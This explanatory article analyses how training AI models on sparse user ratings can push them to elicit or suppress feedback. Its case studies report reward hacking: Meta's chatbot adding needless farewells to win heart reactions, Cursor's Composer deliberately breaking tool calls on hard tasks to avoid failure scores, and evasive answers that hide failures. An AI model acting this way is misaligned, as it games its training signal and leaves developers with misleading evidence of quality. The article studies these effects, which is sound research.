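# When AI models can influence which of their outputs get rated

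## How do user ratings train a model, and what happens to the outputs nobody rates?

Many companies that offer AI chatbots, coding assistants and similar products collect users' reactions to the outputs. A user may click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, add a heart emoji to a message, or accept an edit that the assistant proposes. Some companies then train the model on these reactions to make it produce more of the kinds of outputs people liked. Most outputs never get a reaction. Whether one does depends on the user, the design of the product, and the output itself. For example, an answer that ends with a friendly question may get more clicks than an equally good answer without one. Training on ratings can therefore change how often people rate a model's outputs, as well as how good those outputs are.

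### Training a model on scores

One can treat a language model as a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output in each situation. The situation, x, is the model's whole input, including the user's question and the conversation so far. The output, y, is the reply, and π(y | x) is the probability of that reply in that situation. The model draws one reply at random according to these probabilities, so the same question can get different answers.

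In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, the output receives a numerical score (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The algorithm first subtracts a reference value, the baseline b, from each score, so a reply that scores 0.7 becomes more probable if the baseline is 0.5 and less probable if it is 0.9. Engineers usually set the baseline near the model's current average score because this makes learning steadier. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) relies on a standard result: the model still moves toward higher scores on average, whatever the baseline, provided that the baseline does not depend on the output chosen. That result assumes that every output gets a score. Users leave most outputs unrated, so the choice of baseline starts to affect what the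 model learns on average.

The scores come from people, either directly or through a model trained on their ratings. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual two-stage procedure. Engineers first train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict how much people would like a given output. They then run reinforcement learning with those predictions as the scores, often with a penalty that keeps the new policy close to the old one. The reward model can score outputs that no person has read, so any bias in the ratings it learned from spreads to those outputs too.

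For the best-known chatbots, the people who provide the judgments for this process are mostly paid workers. A developer hires them through a data vendor, gives them detailed instructions and receives their judgments in weekly batches. Lambert's example of a small contract is roughly $500,000. Typically the workers see two answers to the same question and say which is better. Ratings from ordinary users cost less, and those users may want different things than the workers do. In the Meta paper *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that annotators who follow a rulebook poorly represent the public, which has its own goals and tastes.

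A more important difference here is that paid workers have to judge every output they are shown, while users can ignore the rating buttons and nearly always do.

Some companies use feedback from rating buttons only to compare models, not to train them. But according to *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024), OpenAI combined ChatGPT users' reports of false statements with other labelled comparisons to train reward models that made GPT-4 less prone than GPT-3.5 to invent facts.

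### Quality, score and response

Suppose the model has produced output y in situation x. Let Q be the true quality of that output, roughly the verdict that a well-informed person would reach after checking it. Let R equal 1 if a user rates the output and 0 if nobody does. Let F be the rating itself, which a developer sees only when R = 1. A rating here means any reaction that the training process turns into a score, and silence means the absence of one. Two quantities then describe how users respond:

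e(x, y) = P(R = 1 | x, y), the response rate

m(x, y) = E[F | R = 1, x, y], the mean rating among those who do rate

Suppose 2 in every 100 users who received a certain answer would rate it, and three quarters of those would click thumbs-up. If thumbs-up scores 1 and thumbs-down scores 0, the share of users who rate is e = 0.02 and their average score is m = 0.75. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026), a paper from Cisco, uses nearly the same set-up to estimate how good a deployed chatbot is.

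A model's choice of words can affect Q, m and e separately. Suppose a user asks for help with a broken spreadsheet formula. Q depends on whether the new formula works. Complimenting the user's spreadsheet skills may raise m without changing how good the formula is. A closing request for a thumbs-up if the formula worked may raise e, because more users will think of clicking. Influence over e would remain a problem even if every rater judged the answers perfectly.

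A model elicits feedback when its behaviour makes users more likely to rate its outputs, and suppresses feedback when its behaviour makes them less likely to. Neither term implies that the model is planning, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more common whether or not the model has any representation of the rating buttons or the people who click them.

### How many people leave ratings, and who they are

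Users of deployed products rate between a few percent and a small fraction of one percent of outputs. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes an AI tool that comments on scientific papers. Over thirteen weeks, its users saw 27,587 comments and voted on 690 of them, or 2.5%. Users of the Asta research tools, which write reports on the scientific literature, left a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on fewer than 2% of reports, according to *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026). *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) gives a rate of 0.6% of turns for a coding assistant inside Google. Users of Meta's chatbot left heart reactions on about 0.1% of messages.

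Survey results are very different. Cooper and Zafiroglu questioned 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, and 76% said they had used the thumbs buttons. Of those, just over half said they clicked them at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. The survey's design helps explain the difference. The researchers were trying to reach people who give feedback, relied on respondents' memories, and state that their sample represents no wider group. Comparisons within the sample are more useful. Daily users were more likely than others to click the thumbs, and people with earlier experience of AI tools were more likely to write comments, though both associations were weak. Among the few respondents who had never given feedback, the most common reason, given by 35%, was that they did not know they could.

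The evidence is mixed on whether people give feedback mainly when they are pleased or when they are annoyed. Morandi and Viswanathan assume that dissatisfied users are more likely to respond. But Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found in *Who's in Charge?* that 79.8% of 563,612 ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude were positive. Votes on the paper-review tool also leaned positive, with 1.44 upvotes for each downvote. At Google, by contrast, Nam and colleagues looked at what programmers typed next and found a negative tone in about 7% of turns and a positive tone in about 1%.

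These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the share of positive ratings does not show whether satisfied or dissatisfied users are more likely to rate. Suppose that Claude's users click thumbs-up when satisfied and thumbs-down when not, and that 80% of the ratings are positive. If 95% of all answers satisfied users, then dissatisfied users were nearly five times as likely to rate. If only 60% did, then satisfied users were more than two and a half times as likely to rate. Sharma and colleagues suspect that both very good and very bad conversations are over-represented.

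Some of the pattern comes from the product's design. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a collaboration between academic researchers and eBay, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features. Eight offered no way to give feedback. The others almost always asked for negative feedback, but asked for positive feedback much less often or in less detail. Some buttons appeared only when the user hovered over the text or held a finger on it, and some products that accepted ratings on the web didn't accept them on a phone. So when a developer compares response rates across two products, or two versions of one, any difference may come from how each collects feedback.

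### Missing at random and missing not at random

Statisticians classify missing data by why it is missing. Ratings are "missing at random" if outputs that match on everything the developer has recorded are equally likely to be rated, whatever rating they would have received. If the chance of being rated still depends on what the rating would have been, they are "missing not at random."

In a hypothetical example, an assistant gives 1,000 answers, half about coding and half about cooking, and 800 of them are good. Users who rate answers do so honestly, giving good ones a thumbs-up and bad ones a thumbs-down. In case A, users rate 10% of coding answers and 2% of cooking answers, regardless of quality. In case B, they rate 2% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, regardless of topic.

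| Topic | Answers | Good answers | Case A: up / down | Case B: up / down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 500 | 450 | 45 / 5 | 9 / 10 |
| Cooking | 500 | 350 | 7 / 3 | 7 / 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 52 / 8 | 16 / 40 |

In case A the raw share of thumbs-up is 87%, which is too high because coders rate more often and get better answers. The developer can correct this by calculating the share for each topic (90% and 70%) and weighting the topics equally, which gives the true 80%. This works because the ratings are missing at random once the developer takes the topic into account. In case B the raw share is 29%, and the same correction only raises it to 33%. The developer can't detect the problem from the counts, because nine up and ten down on 500 coding answers is also what one would expect from an assistant with only 237 good coding answers, whose users all rated at the same rate of 3.8%.

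Morandi and Viswanathan cite a deployed system in which 34% of ratings were positive while the estimated true quality was 83%. The 83% estimate warrants caution because it comes from an earlier filing on their own correction method. But they are right that, without outside information about who responds, many combinations of quality and response rate fit the same counts equally well.

The probability of a reaction, e(x, y), depends on the output y, which the model produces, whereas textbook cases of missing data usually treat non-response as a characteristic of the people surveyed. Wang and colleagues give a simple example in which the reaction is copying text. People often copy a good answer to a factual question because they need it for a document, but they rarely copy anything from an open-ended chat, however much they enjoyed it. A policy that shifted from chatting toward supplying neat,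 quotable facts would collect more reactions even if it pleased nobody more than before.

### What silence can mean

A user who doesn't rate an output may have got what they needed, or may have given up. They may not have seen the button, or may have seen it but not wanted to break their concentration, which is the explanation Nam and colleagues offer for the low feedback rate at Google. Wang and colleagues sort the possibilities by whether the user liked the output and whether they were inclined to react. If the log records only favourable reactions, such as copying, users who disliked the output look the same as users who liked it but weren't inclined to react.

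Even a click can be ambiguous. The paper-review tool had a "resolve" button for marking a comment as dealt with. Users pressed it on 24% of the comments they had voted up and 41% of those they had voted down. Some evidently used it to dismiss comments they disagreed with. To avoid guessing, the system in *Learning through Discernment* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether each user's reaction amounts to a clear verdict. The model's instructions list silence and moving on without comment among the reactions that don't count as one.

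Reinforcement learning has a formal version of the same point, called a monitored Markov decision process, in which rewards exist but the learner does not always see them. An unobserved reward has its own symbol, distinct from zero. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The learner sees no more rewards, but the task is the same, and the supervisor would still give the same scores if present. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) distinguishes this from the more familiar problem of sparse rewards, where the learner sees every score but most are zero. Missing user ratings are closer to the absent supervisor's scores than to zeros, though engineers can easily treat them as zeros.

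### Three ways to handle an unrated output

Any way a training process handles an unrated output amounts to giving it a score. We call that score the value of silence, c.

The developer can discard unrated outputs. MacGlashan and colleagues do this with their robot, whose policy doesn't change when the trainer gives no feedback. When ratings train the policy directly, discarding an unrated output has the same effect as scoring it at the baseline (c = b). If the developer instead trains a reward model on only the rated outputs, that model will still score kinds of output that people seldom rate, by extrapolating from the few ratings those outputs received.

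Another option is to give every unrated output the same fixed score. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) uses a standard algorithm that replaces every unknown reward with zero or with the lowest possible value. Han and colleagues at Meta did something similar. They labelled each message 1 if a user had given it a heart and 0 if not, and trained a reward model to predict the label. Since a heart is always favourable, m is 1 for every message and the expected label is e(x, y), so the reward model was predicting the response rate. The researchers found that it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals of unsafe requests, because people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has turned them down. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on a separate safety reward to offset the bias.

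The remaining option is to fill in a predicted score. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) describes a Microsoft support assistant that asked users whether its answer had solved their problem. Users could say yes, say no or decline to answer, and the team used the reply as its main reward. A developer with such data could train a model on the replies and use it to estimate the missing ones. The filled-in score c would then vary from one output to the next, which is more sensible than using the same number for every unrated output. But the predictions are based only on users who replied. If the silent users differ from them in ways the records do not capture, as in case B above, the predicted scores will be wrong in the same direction as the ratings.

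### Raters respond to how the model used to behave

There is good evidence that m, and possibly e, depends on what the rater has come to expect as well as on the situation and the output. MacGlashan and colleagues asked people on Amazon's crowdwork site to train a virtual dog to cross a grid to a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided green squares. After every step, participants moved a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and 50 (praise and treats), with "do nothing" at zero. The dog's moves followed a script. In the first two rounds it behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group, and in the third round every dog took the same passable route.

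On average, people who had watched a bad dog gave the first step of that third round a score of 9.8. Those who had watched a passable dog gave the same step −18.3, and those who had watched a good dog gave it −10.8. The last two groups did not differ significantly. People seem to have been rewarding improvement as much as the action itself.

Participants had to respond to every step, so the experiment measured only the score they gave and cannot show whether people stop responding when a learner improves. MacGlashan and colleagues point to earlier studies in which trainers gave less and less feedback as training went on. They suggest that trainers may stop commenting on behaviour they have come to take for granted, or may get tired. If the first explanation is right, the response rate would fall for the behaviour a trainer had succeeded in teaching, and a developer who counted silence as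 zero would begin to train the learner out of that behaviour.

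## When does a model gain from being rated, or from not being rated?

Training pushes a model towards being rated when its ratings are likely to be higher than the score an unrated output gets, and away from being rated when they are likely to be lower. The derivation and numerical examples below are original, though several papers contain parts of the result for other settings.

### The expected score of an output

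Of the users who see an output, a share e rate it, and their ratings average m. The others stay silent, and the training process gives each silence the score c. The output's expected score is therefore

e·m + (1 − e)·c = c + e(m − c)

The first c on the right is the same for every output, so outputs differ only in the second term, which is the response rate multiplied by the gap between the mean rating m and the value of silence c. When m is above c, an extra rating raises the score on average, and training favours outputs that more users rate. When m is below c, an extra rating lowers the score on average, and training favours outputs that fewer users rate. When m equals c, the response rate has no effect.

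Suppose ratings run from −1 (thumbs-down) to +1 (thumbs-up) and an unrated output scores c. If c is −1, being rated can never lower an output's score, and if c is +1, being rated can never raise it. If c is 0, popular outputs gain from being rated and unpopular ones lose. When Han and colleagues trained on heart reactions at Meta, outputs with no reaction got the lowest score on the scale, so getting a reaction could never lower an output's score.

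The response rate usually has more room to grow than the mean rating. With c = 0, doubling the response rate e is worth as much as doubling the mean rating m. Doubling a mean rating of 0.3 requires the share of thumbs-up among raters to rise from 65% to 80%, and the mean can't double again after that. Doubling a response rate of 2% requires two more users in every hundred to click, and the rate could then double several more times.

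### Why discarding unrated outputs is not neutral

Training only on rated outputs has the same effect as scoring unrated outputs at the baseline, so it still assigns them a value. This follows from the mathematics of the policy gradient, the standard method for this kind of training.

For each output, the algorithm works out how to change the model's parameters to make that output more probable, a direction written ∇log π(y | x). It then moves the parameters in that direction by an amount proportional to the score minus the baseline b. If every unrated output scores c, the average update is

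E[(c + e(m − c) − b) ∇log π(y | x)]

Lambert gives the identity that makes baselines harmless in ordinary training. When ∇log π(y | x) is multiplied by any number that does not depend on the output, the result averages to zero. This is because probabilities sum to one, so an equal push on every output cancels out. The stand-alone c and b therefore average to zero, and each output keeps the weight e(m − c).

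If the developer discards unrated outputs instead, an output contributes only when somebody rates it. That happens with probability e, and the average contribution is then m − b. The average update becomes

E[e(m − b) ∇log π(y | x)]

This is the same expression with b in place of c. The baseline no longer cancels because e multiplies it, and e differs between outputs. A positive baseline adds a push towards a lower response rate, and that push grows with the baseline.

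*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that the baseline also affects what a model learns from outputs its current policy did not produce. Lowering the baseline trains the model less strongly against low-scoring outputs and moves it towards imitating whatever is in the data. Rated outputs are a skewed sample of what the model produces, so a low enough baseline would teach the model to imitate the kinds of output that people rate.

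Engineers who discard unrated outputs would naturally set b to the average of the ratings they have collected. The update then points in the direction that raises this average fastest, which follows from applying the quotient rule to E[e·m]/E[e]. Better answers raise the average, and so do answers that draw no reaction from users who would otherwise have complained.

### A farewell and an evasion

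Two pairs of outputs, with invented numbers, show how much a model's gain from being rated depends on how unrated outputs are treated. In the first pair, the model gives either a plain answer or the same answer with a warm farewell, which prompts three times as many users to click a rating. In the second, a user asks for something hard, and the model either attempts it and often fails or replies so vaguely that few users react. The users who do react are equally unhappy with both replies.

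| Output | e | m | Expected score if silence scores 0 | Expected score if unrated outputs are discarded, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 2% | +0.2 | 0.004 | 0.298 |
| Same answer with farewell | 6% | +0.2 | 0.012 | 0.294 |
| Attempt at a hard task | 8% | −0.4 | −0.032 | 0.244 |
| Evasive answer | 0.5% | −0.4 | −0.002 | 0.2965 |

When an unrated output scores 0, training favours the farewell and the evasion. Discarding unrated outputs instead makes training disfavour the farewell, because a mean rating of 0.2 is now worse than no rating, which counts as 0.3. But it increases the evasion's lead from 0.030 to 0.0525.

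The attempt can score lower than the evasion even if its raters are much happier with it than the evasion's raters are with the evasion. If an unrated response counts as 0, the attempt needs a mean rating above −0.025 to score higher, even though 70% of the evasion's few ratings are negative. That takes almost as many thumbs-up as thumbs-down.

No single value of c, the score given to silence, fixes both pairs. Training stops favouring the farewell only if c is at least 0.2, and it favours the attempt only if c is below −0.4. To make the response rate irrelevant in both pairs, the developer would have to score silence at 0.2 in the first pair and −0.4 in the second, which requires a prediction for each case.

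These differences are small compared with the randomness of individual clicks. The farewell's lead of 0.008 would reach two standard errors only after roughly 5,000 outputs of each kind. A small trial could easily miss an effect that a product with millions of daily conversations would reinforce.

### Evidence from answers that run out of space

Reasoning models let us test this arithmetic without users. Developers often train these models on maths problems with a limit on answer length. An answer that reaches the limit breaks off before its conclusion, so nobody knows whether it would have been correct.

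The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that began training with a limit of about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words). About 40% of its answers hit the limit, and the developers scored those at 0, the same as wrong answers. They showed that the model's average score was the share of answers that finished multiplied by the accuracy of the finished ones, which is e·m with c = 0. In the first 100 training steps, the model improved its score mainly by finishing more often, while the accuracy of its finished answers fell sharply.

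The team then tried leaving unfinished answers out of both the update and the baseline. As intended, finished answers became more accurate, but the share of unfinished answers rose steadily and accuracy across all answers fell, which the team thought looked like "a form of reward hacking." In a third version, unfinished answers counted as zeros in the baseline but did not otherwise contribute. This lowers b, so the formula predicts a weaker push towards unfinished answers, and the results did fall between those of the other two versions. All three versions were equally accurate once answers could be up to 32,000 tokens long, and the team went back to scoring unfinished answers at zero.

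*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) reports the same pattern in coding models. Answers grew towards the length limit faster when the researchers excluded more of the cut-off answers from training, though excluding 30% of them had about as much effect as excluding them all.

These experiments support the predicted direction but provide little evidence about how quickly a chatbot would change. A length limit applies the same way to every answer, and well over half of Skywork's answers received a real score. By contrast, chatbot users rate at most a few percent of answers, and their willingness to rate varies for many reasons the model cannot affect.

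### Reward models and selective raters

A reward model trained only on rated outputs predicts m and scores every output, so the policy gains nothing directly from a higher or lower response rate. It can still gain indirectly, because m is an average over the people who chose to respond, and the policy's wording can change who responds.

Suppose 1,000 users receive an answer. Half are pleased and would rate it +1, and half are displeased and would rate it −1. If 2% of the pleased users and 10% of the displeased users respond, the developer sees 10 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down, and m is −0.67. Now suppose the answer ends with an apology that makes people reluctant to complain, and the displeased users' response rate falls to 2%. The developer sees 10 of each, and m rises to 0, although nobody is happier. Without the apology, the model would have had to please about 83% of users to raise m to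 0.

In this example the apology makes the ratings more accurate, since the true average opinion is 0. But training would also reward going past that point, because wording that cut the displeased users' response rate to 0.5% would lift m to +0.6. The model could also go from −0.67 to 0 by encouraging pleased users to click, if their response rate rose from 2% to 10%. Since m depends only on the ratio between the two groups' response rates, a reward model like this can favour eliciting feedback from happy users as well as suppressing it from unhappy ones.

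Morandi and Viswanathan simulated how far selective rating can move an average. They took about 10,000 answers from a public dataset, roughly 62% of which GPT-4 had scored as good, and simulated users who rated honestly but did not always respond. The answers stayed the same while the response rates varied. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, the raw share of thumbs-up was 2.5 percentage points away from the true share. When dissatisfied users were up to three times as likely to respond, depending on the topic, the error was 18 points, and it rose to 36 points when the maximum was ten times and 43 when it was thirty. The model in the simulation could not influence these ratios, but a policy with some influence over them could gain a lot.

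Developers at Meta met a similar problem. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a small study in which models that predicted thumbs-up and continued conversation ranked chatbots much as the company's ordinary reward model did, but the team judged them unsuitable as a direct source of reward. Users often clicked thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good-nights are common, and they tended to skip clarifying questions and rate the final answer. As a result, the thumbs model scored long answers above questions. The balance of positive and negative ratings also varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict ratings from the type of request, without assessing the reply.

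A reward model also has to extrapolate to kinds of output that nobody rates. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) studied this in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, using a simulated robot that watered plants and saw its rewards only some of the time. Treating unseen rewards as zero could lead to poor behaviour, and so could discarding them. A learned reward model did better and sometimes brought the robot close to the best possible policy, but it could also extrapolate wrongly. Every reward the robot saw was accurate and came from the right source, whereas a chatbot's ratings come from whichever users choose to respond.

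### Cursor Tab puts a price on silence

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, deliberately chose the value of silence for its Tab model, which predicts a programmer's next edit and can show it as a suggestion. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The model runs every time someone types a character or moves the cursor, over 400 million times a day. Showing a suggestion each time would be very distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing.

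Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion's expected score is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains from showing a suggestion when p is above 25% and loses when p is below it. In the notation used here, m is p − 0.25 and c is 0. By showing or withholding the suggestion, the model determines whether there is a reaction. A developer can set any threshold t in the same way, by scoring acceptance as 1 − t and rejection as −t. *TIAR* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models that can answer "I don't know." If a correct answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and declining 0, the threshold is 50%.

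Cursor's actual reward also depends on a suggestion's size and on the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code. Size matters because a flat reward would be the same for completing a bracket as for writing a whole function. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes this risk in Copilot, a rival to Cursor. GitHub had optimised the original model to maximise acceptance rate, and later realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions.

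Jackson and his co-authors changed Tab itself so that it would not produce unpromising suggestions, rather than training a separate filter to block them. An outside researcher found Copilot using such a filter in 2022. Changing Tab required data from the current model, and Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release each new version to users and collect enough reactions for the next training step.

C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) dates Cursor's new Tab model, trained with reinforcement learning, to 12 September 2025. According to Jackson and colleagues, the model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher in relative terms. Together, these figures suggest that programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) while seeing about a fifth fewer.

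GitHub published comparable figures for three 2025 releases of Copilot's edit suggestions. The last column below is the same multiplication, assuming the acceptance rate is a share of the suggestions shown.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
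| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

GitHub's reinforcement learning used a language model's grades of the suggestions as scores, so its figures don't test the effect of assigning a score to making no suggestion. But they do show that a higher acceptance rate can mislead, because in November the rate rose by more than a quarter while programmers probably accepted slightly fewer suggestions in total. Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2*, about another code editor, argues that an acceptance rate can be too high, because a model can always raise it by making suggestions only when it is nearly certain. Cognition kept the frequency of suggestions constant and looked instead at how much code the model helped people write.

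### How closely models follow the threshold, and why intent is unnecessary

The threshold calculation shows which behaviour would earn the highest score, but trained models follow it only roughly. The best evidence comes from models that can opt out of a question for a fixed score.

In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a small language model earned 1 for a correct number, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. At the model's initial accuracy of about 70%, answering would earn the same on average as declining if the penalty were 2.34. Below this break-even penalty, the model kept answering. At 1.25 times the break-even penalty, it declined 11% of the problems it had previously solved in at most five of eight attempts, and 1% of the others. At four times the break-even penalty, it declined at least 99% of all problems, including every problem it had previously solved in all eight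 attempts.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) varied the score for opting out, while correct answers scored +1 and wrong ones −1. When opting out scored −1, the models answered nearly every question. At −0.9 they answered far fewer, and raising the score to 0 made little further difference, although in theory it should have raised the accuracy needed to justify an answer from 5% to 50%. So a developer who adjusts the score for opting out can expect to influence how often a model submits an answer to be rated, but probably can't set a precise rate.

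The results also help explain why a model can learn to elicit or suppress feedback without intending to. The model in *Honesty Is a Race* declined to answer problems it reliably solved. A model that weighed up its options would have kept answering them, since even at the largest penalty an answer was worth giving if it was at least 90% likely to be right. Training seems instead to have made "I don't know" more likely on all problems.

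Even a program with one adjustable number, the probability of adding a farewell, would learn to elicit feedback. Outputs with the farewell score slightly higher on average, so the training algorithm keeps raising the number. A large model may well have more information to use. Jackson and colleagues presume that Tab has some internal estimate of whether a user will accept a suggestion, which would help it choose better when to make one.

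### When drawing fewer reactions is right

A model is right to suppress feedback when it also spares the user whatever they would have objected to. If Tab withholds a poor suggestion, the programmer keeps typing, and a score of 0 describes the outcome fairly. But when a chatbot avoids a thumbs-down by giving an evasive answer, the user still has the original problem and may have wasted time, so the missing rating hides a failure.

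Even for autocomplete, the harm done by an unwanted suggestion is hard to measure. In *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024) tried to estimate it from the time people spend looking at suggestions. They scored showing nothing at 0 and subtracted a penalty from each suggestion's score for the eye movement and reading it required. With their default values, a five-character suggestion is worth showing if the user has about a 10% chance of accepting it. But when they tested nine people, looking at a suggestion took only 10 milliseconds if it matched what the person wanted to type and 50 if it didn't, regardless of the suggestion's length. If only typing speed mattered, delays this short would justify showing almost every suggestion. They concluded that satisfaction and convenience probably matter more than speed, which leaves a threshold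 such as Cursor's 25% largely to the designer's judgment.

Users also disagree about the right threshold. Cognition found that some users called a model too aggressive while others thought the same model wasn't bold enough, so it added a setting that lets users choose.

This choice is harder for chatbots. An honest "I don't know" is often better than a confident mistake, but it may draw as few reactions as a vague reply. If the honest and vague replies have the same response rate and mean rating, training on those ratings rewards them equally.

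## What have deployed systems learned to do?

Meta and Cursor have each published a case in which training on users' reactions changed whether a model's outputs got rated. Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye, which attracts heart reactions. Cursor's coding agent learned to avoid being rated on work it would probably get wrong. Two better-known cases, a ChatGPT update from April 2025 and a 2024 simulation of vulnerable users, mainly concern how favourable the ratings were.

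### Meta's chatbot says goodbye

Han and colleagues used hearts from Meta AI, the company's general chatbot, where a user can press and hold on a reply and choose a heart. They labelled replies without a heart as 0, so their reward model in effect predicted the response rate. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained on hearts, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in heart reactions in live tests.

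The team then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3) and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies, and training moved it towards the one with the highest score. Meta randomly assigned each user to one version and collected at least a million prompts per version.

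| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

A million prompts produce only about 1,000 hearts, so the 28% rise is about 280 extra hearts. The 95% confidence interval is 19% to 37% for that rise and 0.7% to 18.7% for the 9.7% rise. Both calculations treat every prompt as independent, but one person may send many, so the true uncertainty is probably larger and the smaller rise could be due to chance.

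Farewells tended to receive hearts because users often ended a conversation by giving one. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely to receive a heart as the average message. The models trained on hearts said goodbye even when nobody was leaving. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot, and it answered that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. The version with the 0.3 weight sometimes repeated its goodbyes turn after turn, especially when the user's messages were unclear. Both versions trained on hearts also ended replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the version that was not. Such questions keep the conversation going, which delays the point when people tend to give hearts.

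Han and colleagues found visible reward hacking, meaning behaviour that raises the score without serving the score's purpose, only at the 0.3 weight. That seems too lenient on the 0.1 version, which didn't repeat itself but had nearly tripled its use of "bye" and halved its follow-up questions.

The extra goodbyes can explain only a small part of the extra hearts. If a message with "bye" is always twice as likely as average to get a heart, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by about 2%, while the actual increase was 28%. Even 2% is probably too high, since many of the original farewells went to users who were already leaving and inclined to send a heart. Replies also became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

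This is still the most direct published evidence that training can raise a response rate, because Meta randomised the users and measured the rate of reactions itself. The experiment can't show how much of the rise reflects happier users. A heart is always favourable, so users who enjoy the replies more look the same in the data as users who have become readier to click. The goodbye in answer to a greeting is the clearest sign of elicitation, since hardly anyone who says hello wants a farewell in reply.

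Meta had chosen hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. Users whose ratio of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But this compares different users, so it doesn't show that a heart prompted by a farewell makes anyone more likely to return. The researchers worried that the farewells might increase short-term approval but reduce long-term use.

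The reported loss in helpfulness is 4% for the 0.1 weight and 16% for the 0.3 weight. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scores have no natural zero. The helpfulness reward model was trained on pairs of answers, using a standard formula that turns a difference in scores into a probability of being preferred. If the published scores are on that scale, a gap of 0.25 means that people would prefer a typical reply from the untrained version over one from the 0.3 version about 56% of the time, which is a noticeable loss but a smaller one than "16%" suggests. For the 0.1 version, the figure would be about 52%.

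### Cursor's agent avoids bad scores

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code to carry out a whole request, whereas Cursor Tab only suggests the next edit. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer on live use. Cursor releases a version, collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with it, turns users' responses into scores and updates the model. If the new version passes a set of tests, Cursor releases it and repeats the cycle, which takes about five hours.

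Composer acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to do things like open a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, meaning one the software couldn't carry out. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative score for failing.

Discarding an example has the same effect as scoring it at the baseline, which explains why the broken calls would appear on difficult tasks in particular. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a success scores +1, a failure scores −1 and the baseline is 0.4, the average when 70% of attempts succeed. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a proper attempt has an expected score of −0.6, while a broken call in effect scores 0.4. On a task with a 90% chance, a proper attempt has an expected score of 0.8, which is higher than the broken call's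 0.4. Training therefore favours breaking the call only on the hard task.

An example that produces no update can still become more common because the alternatives become less common. Each failure makes similar attempts less probable on similar tasks. Since probabilities must sum to one, everything else becomes more probable, including the broken calls that the model already makes by accident. Cursor describes Composer as having worked this out and broken its calls deliberately, but the process doesn't require a plan.

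Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. In the invented example, scoring a broken call at −1 would make it worse than any attempt with some chance of success. A penalty of −0.5 would not be enough, because the attempt on the hard task is worth −0.6. Cursor hasn't published the penalty it uses.

Cursor's own filter removed the examples, so users may have been just as ready to react as before. The case therefore shows a model affecting which of its outputs get a score, but not necessarily affecting what people do.

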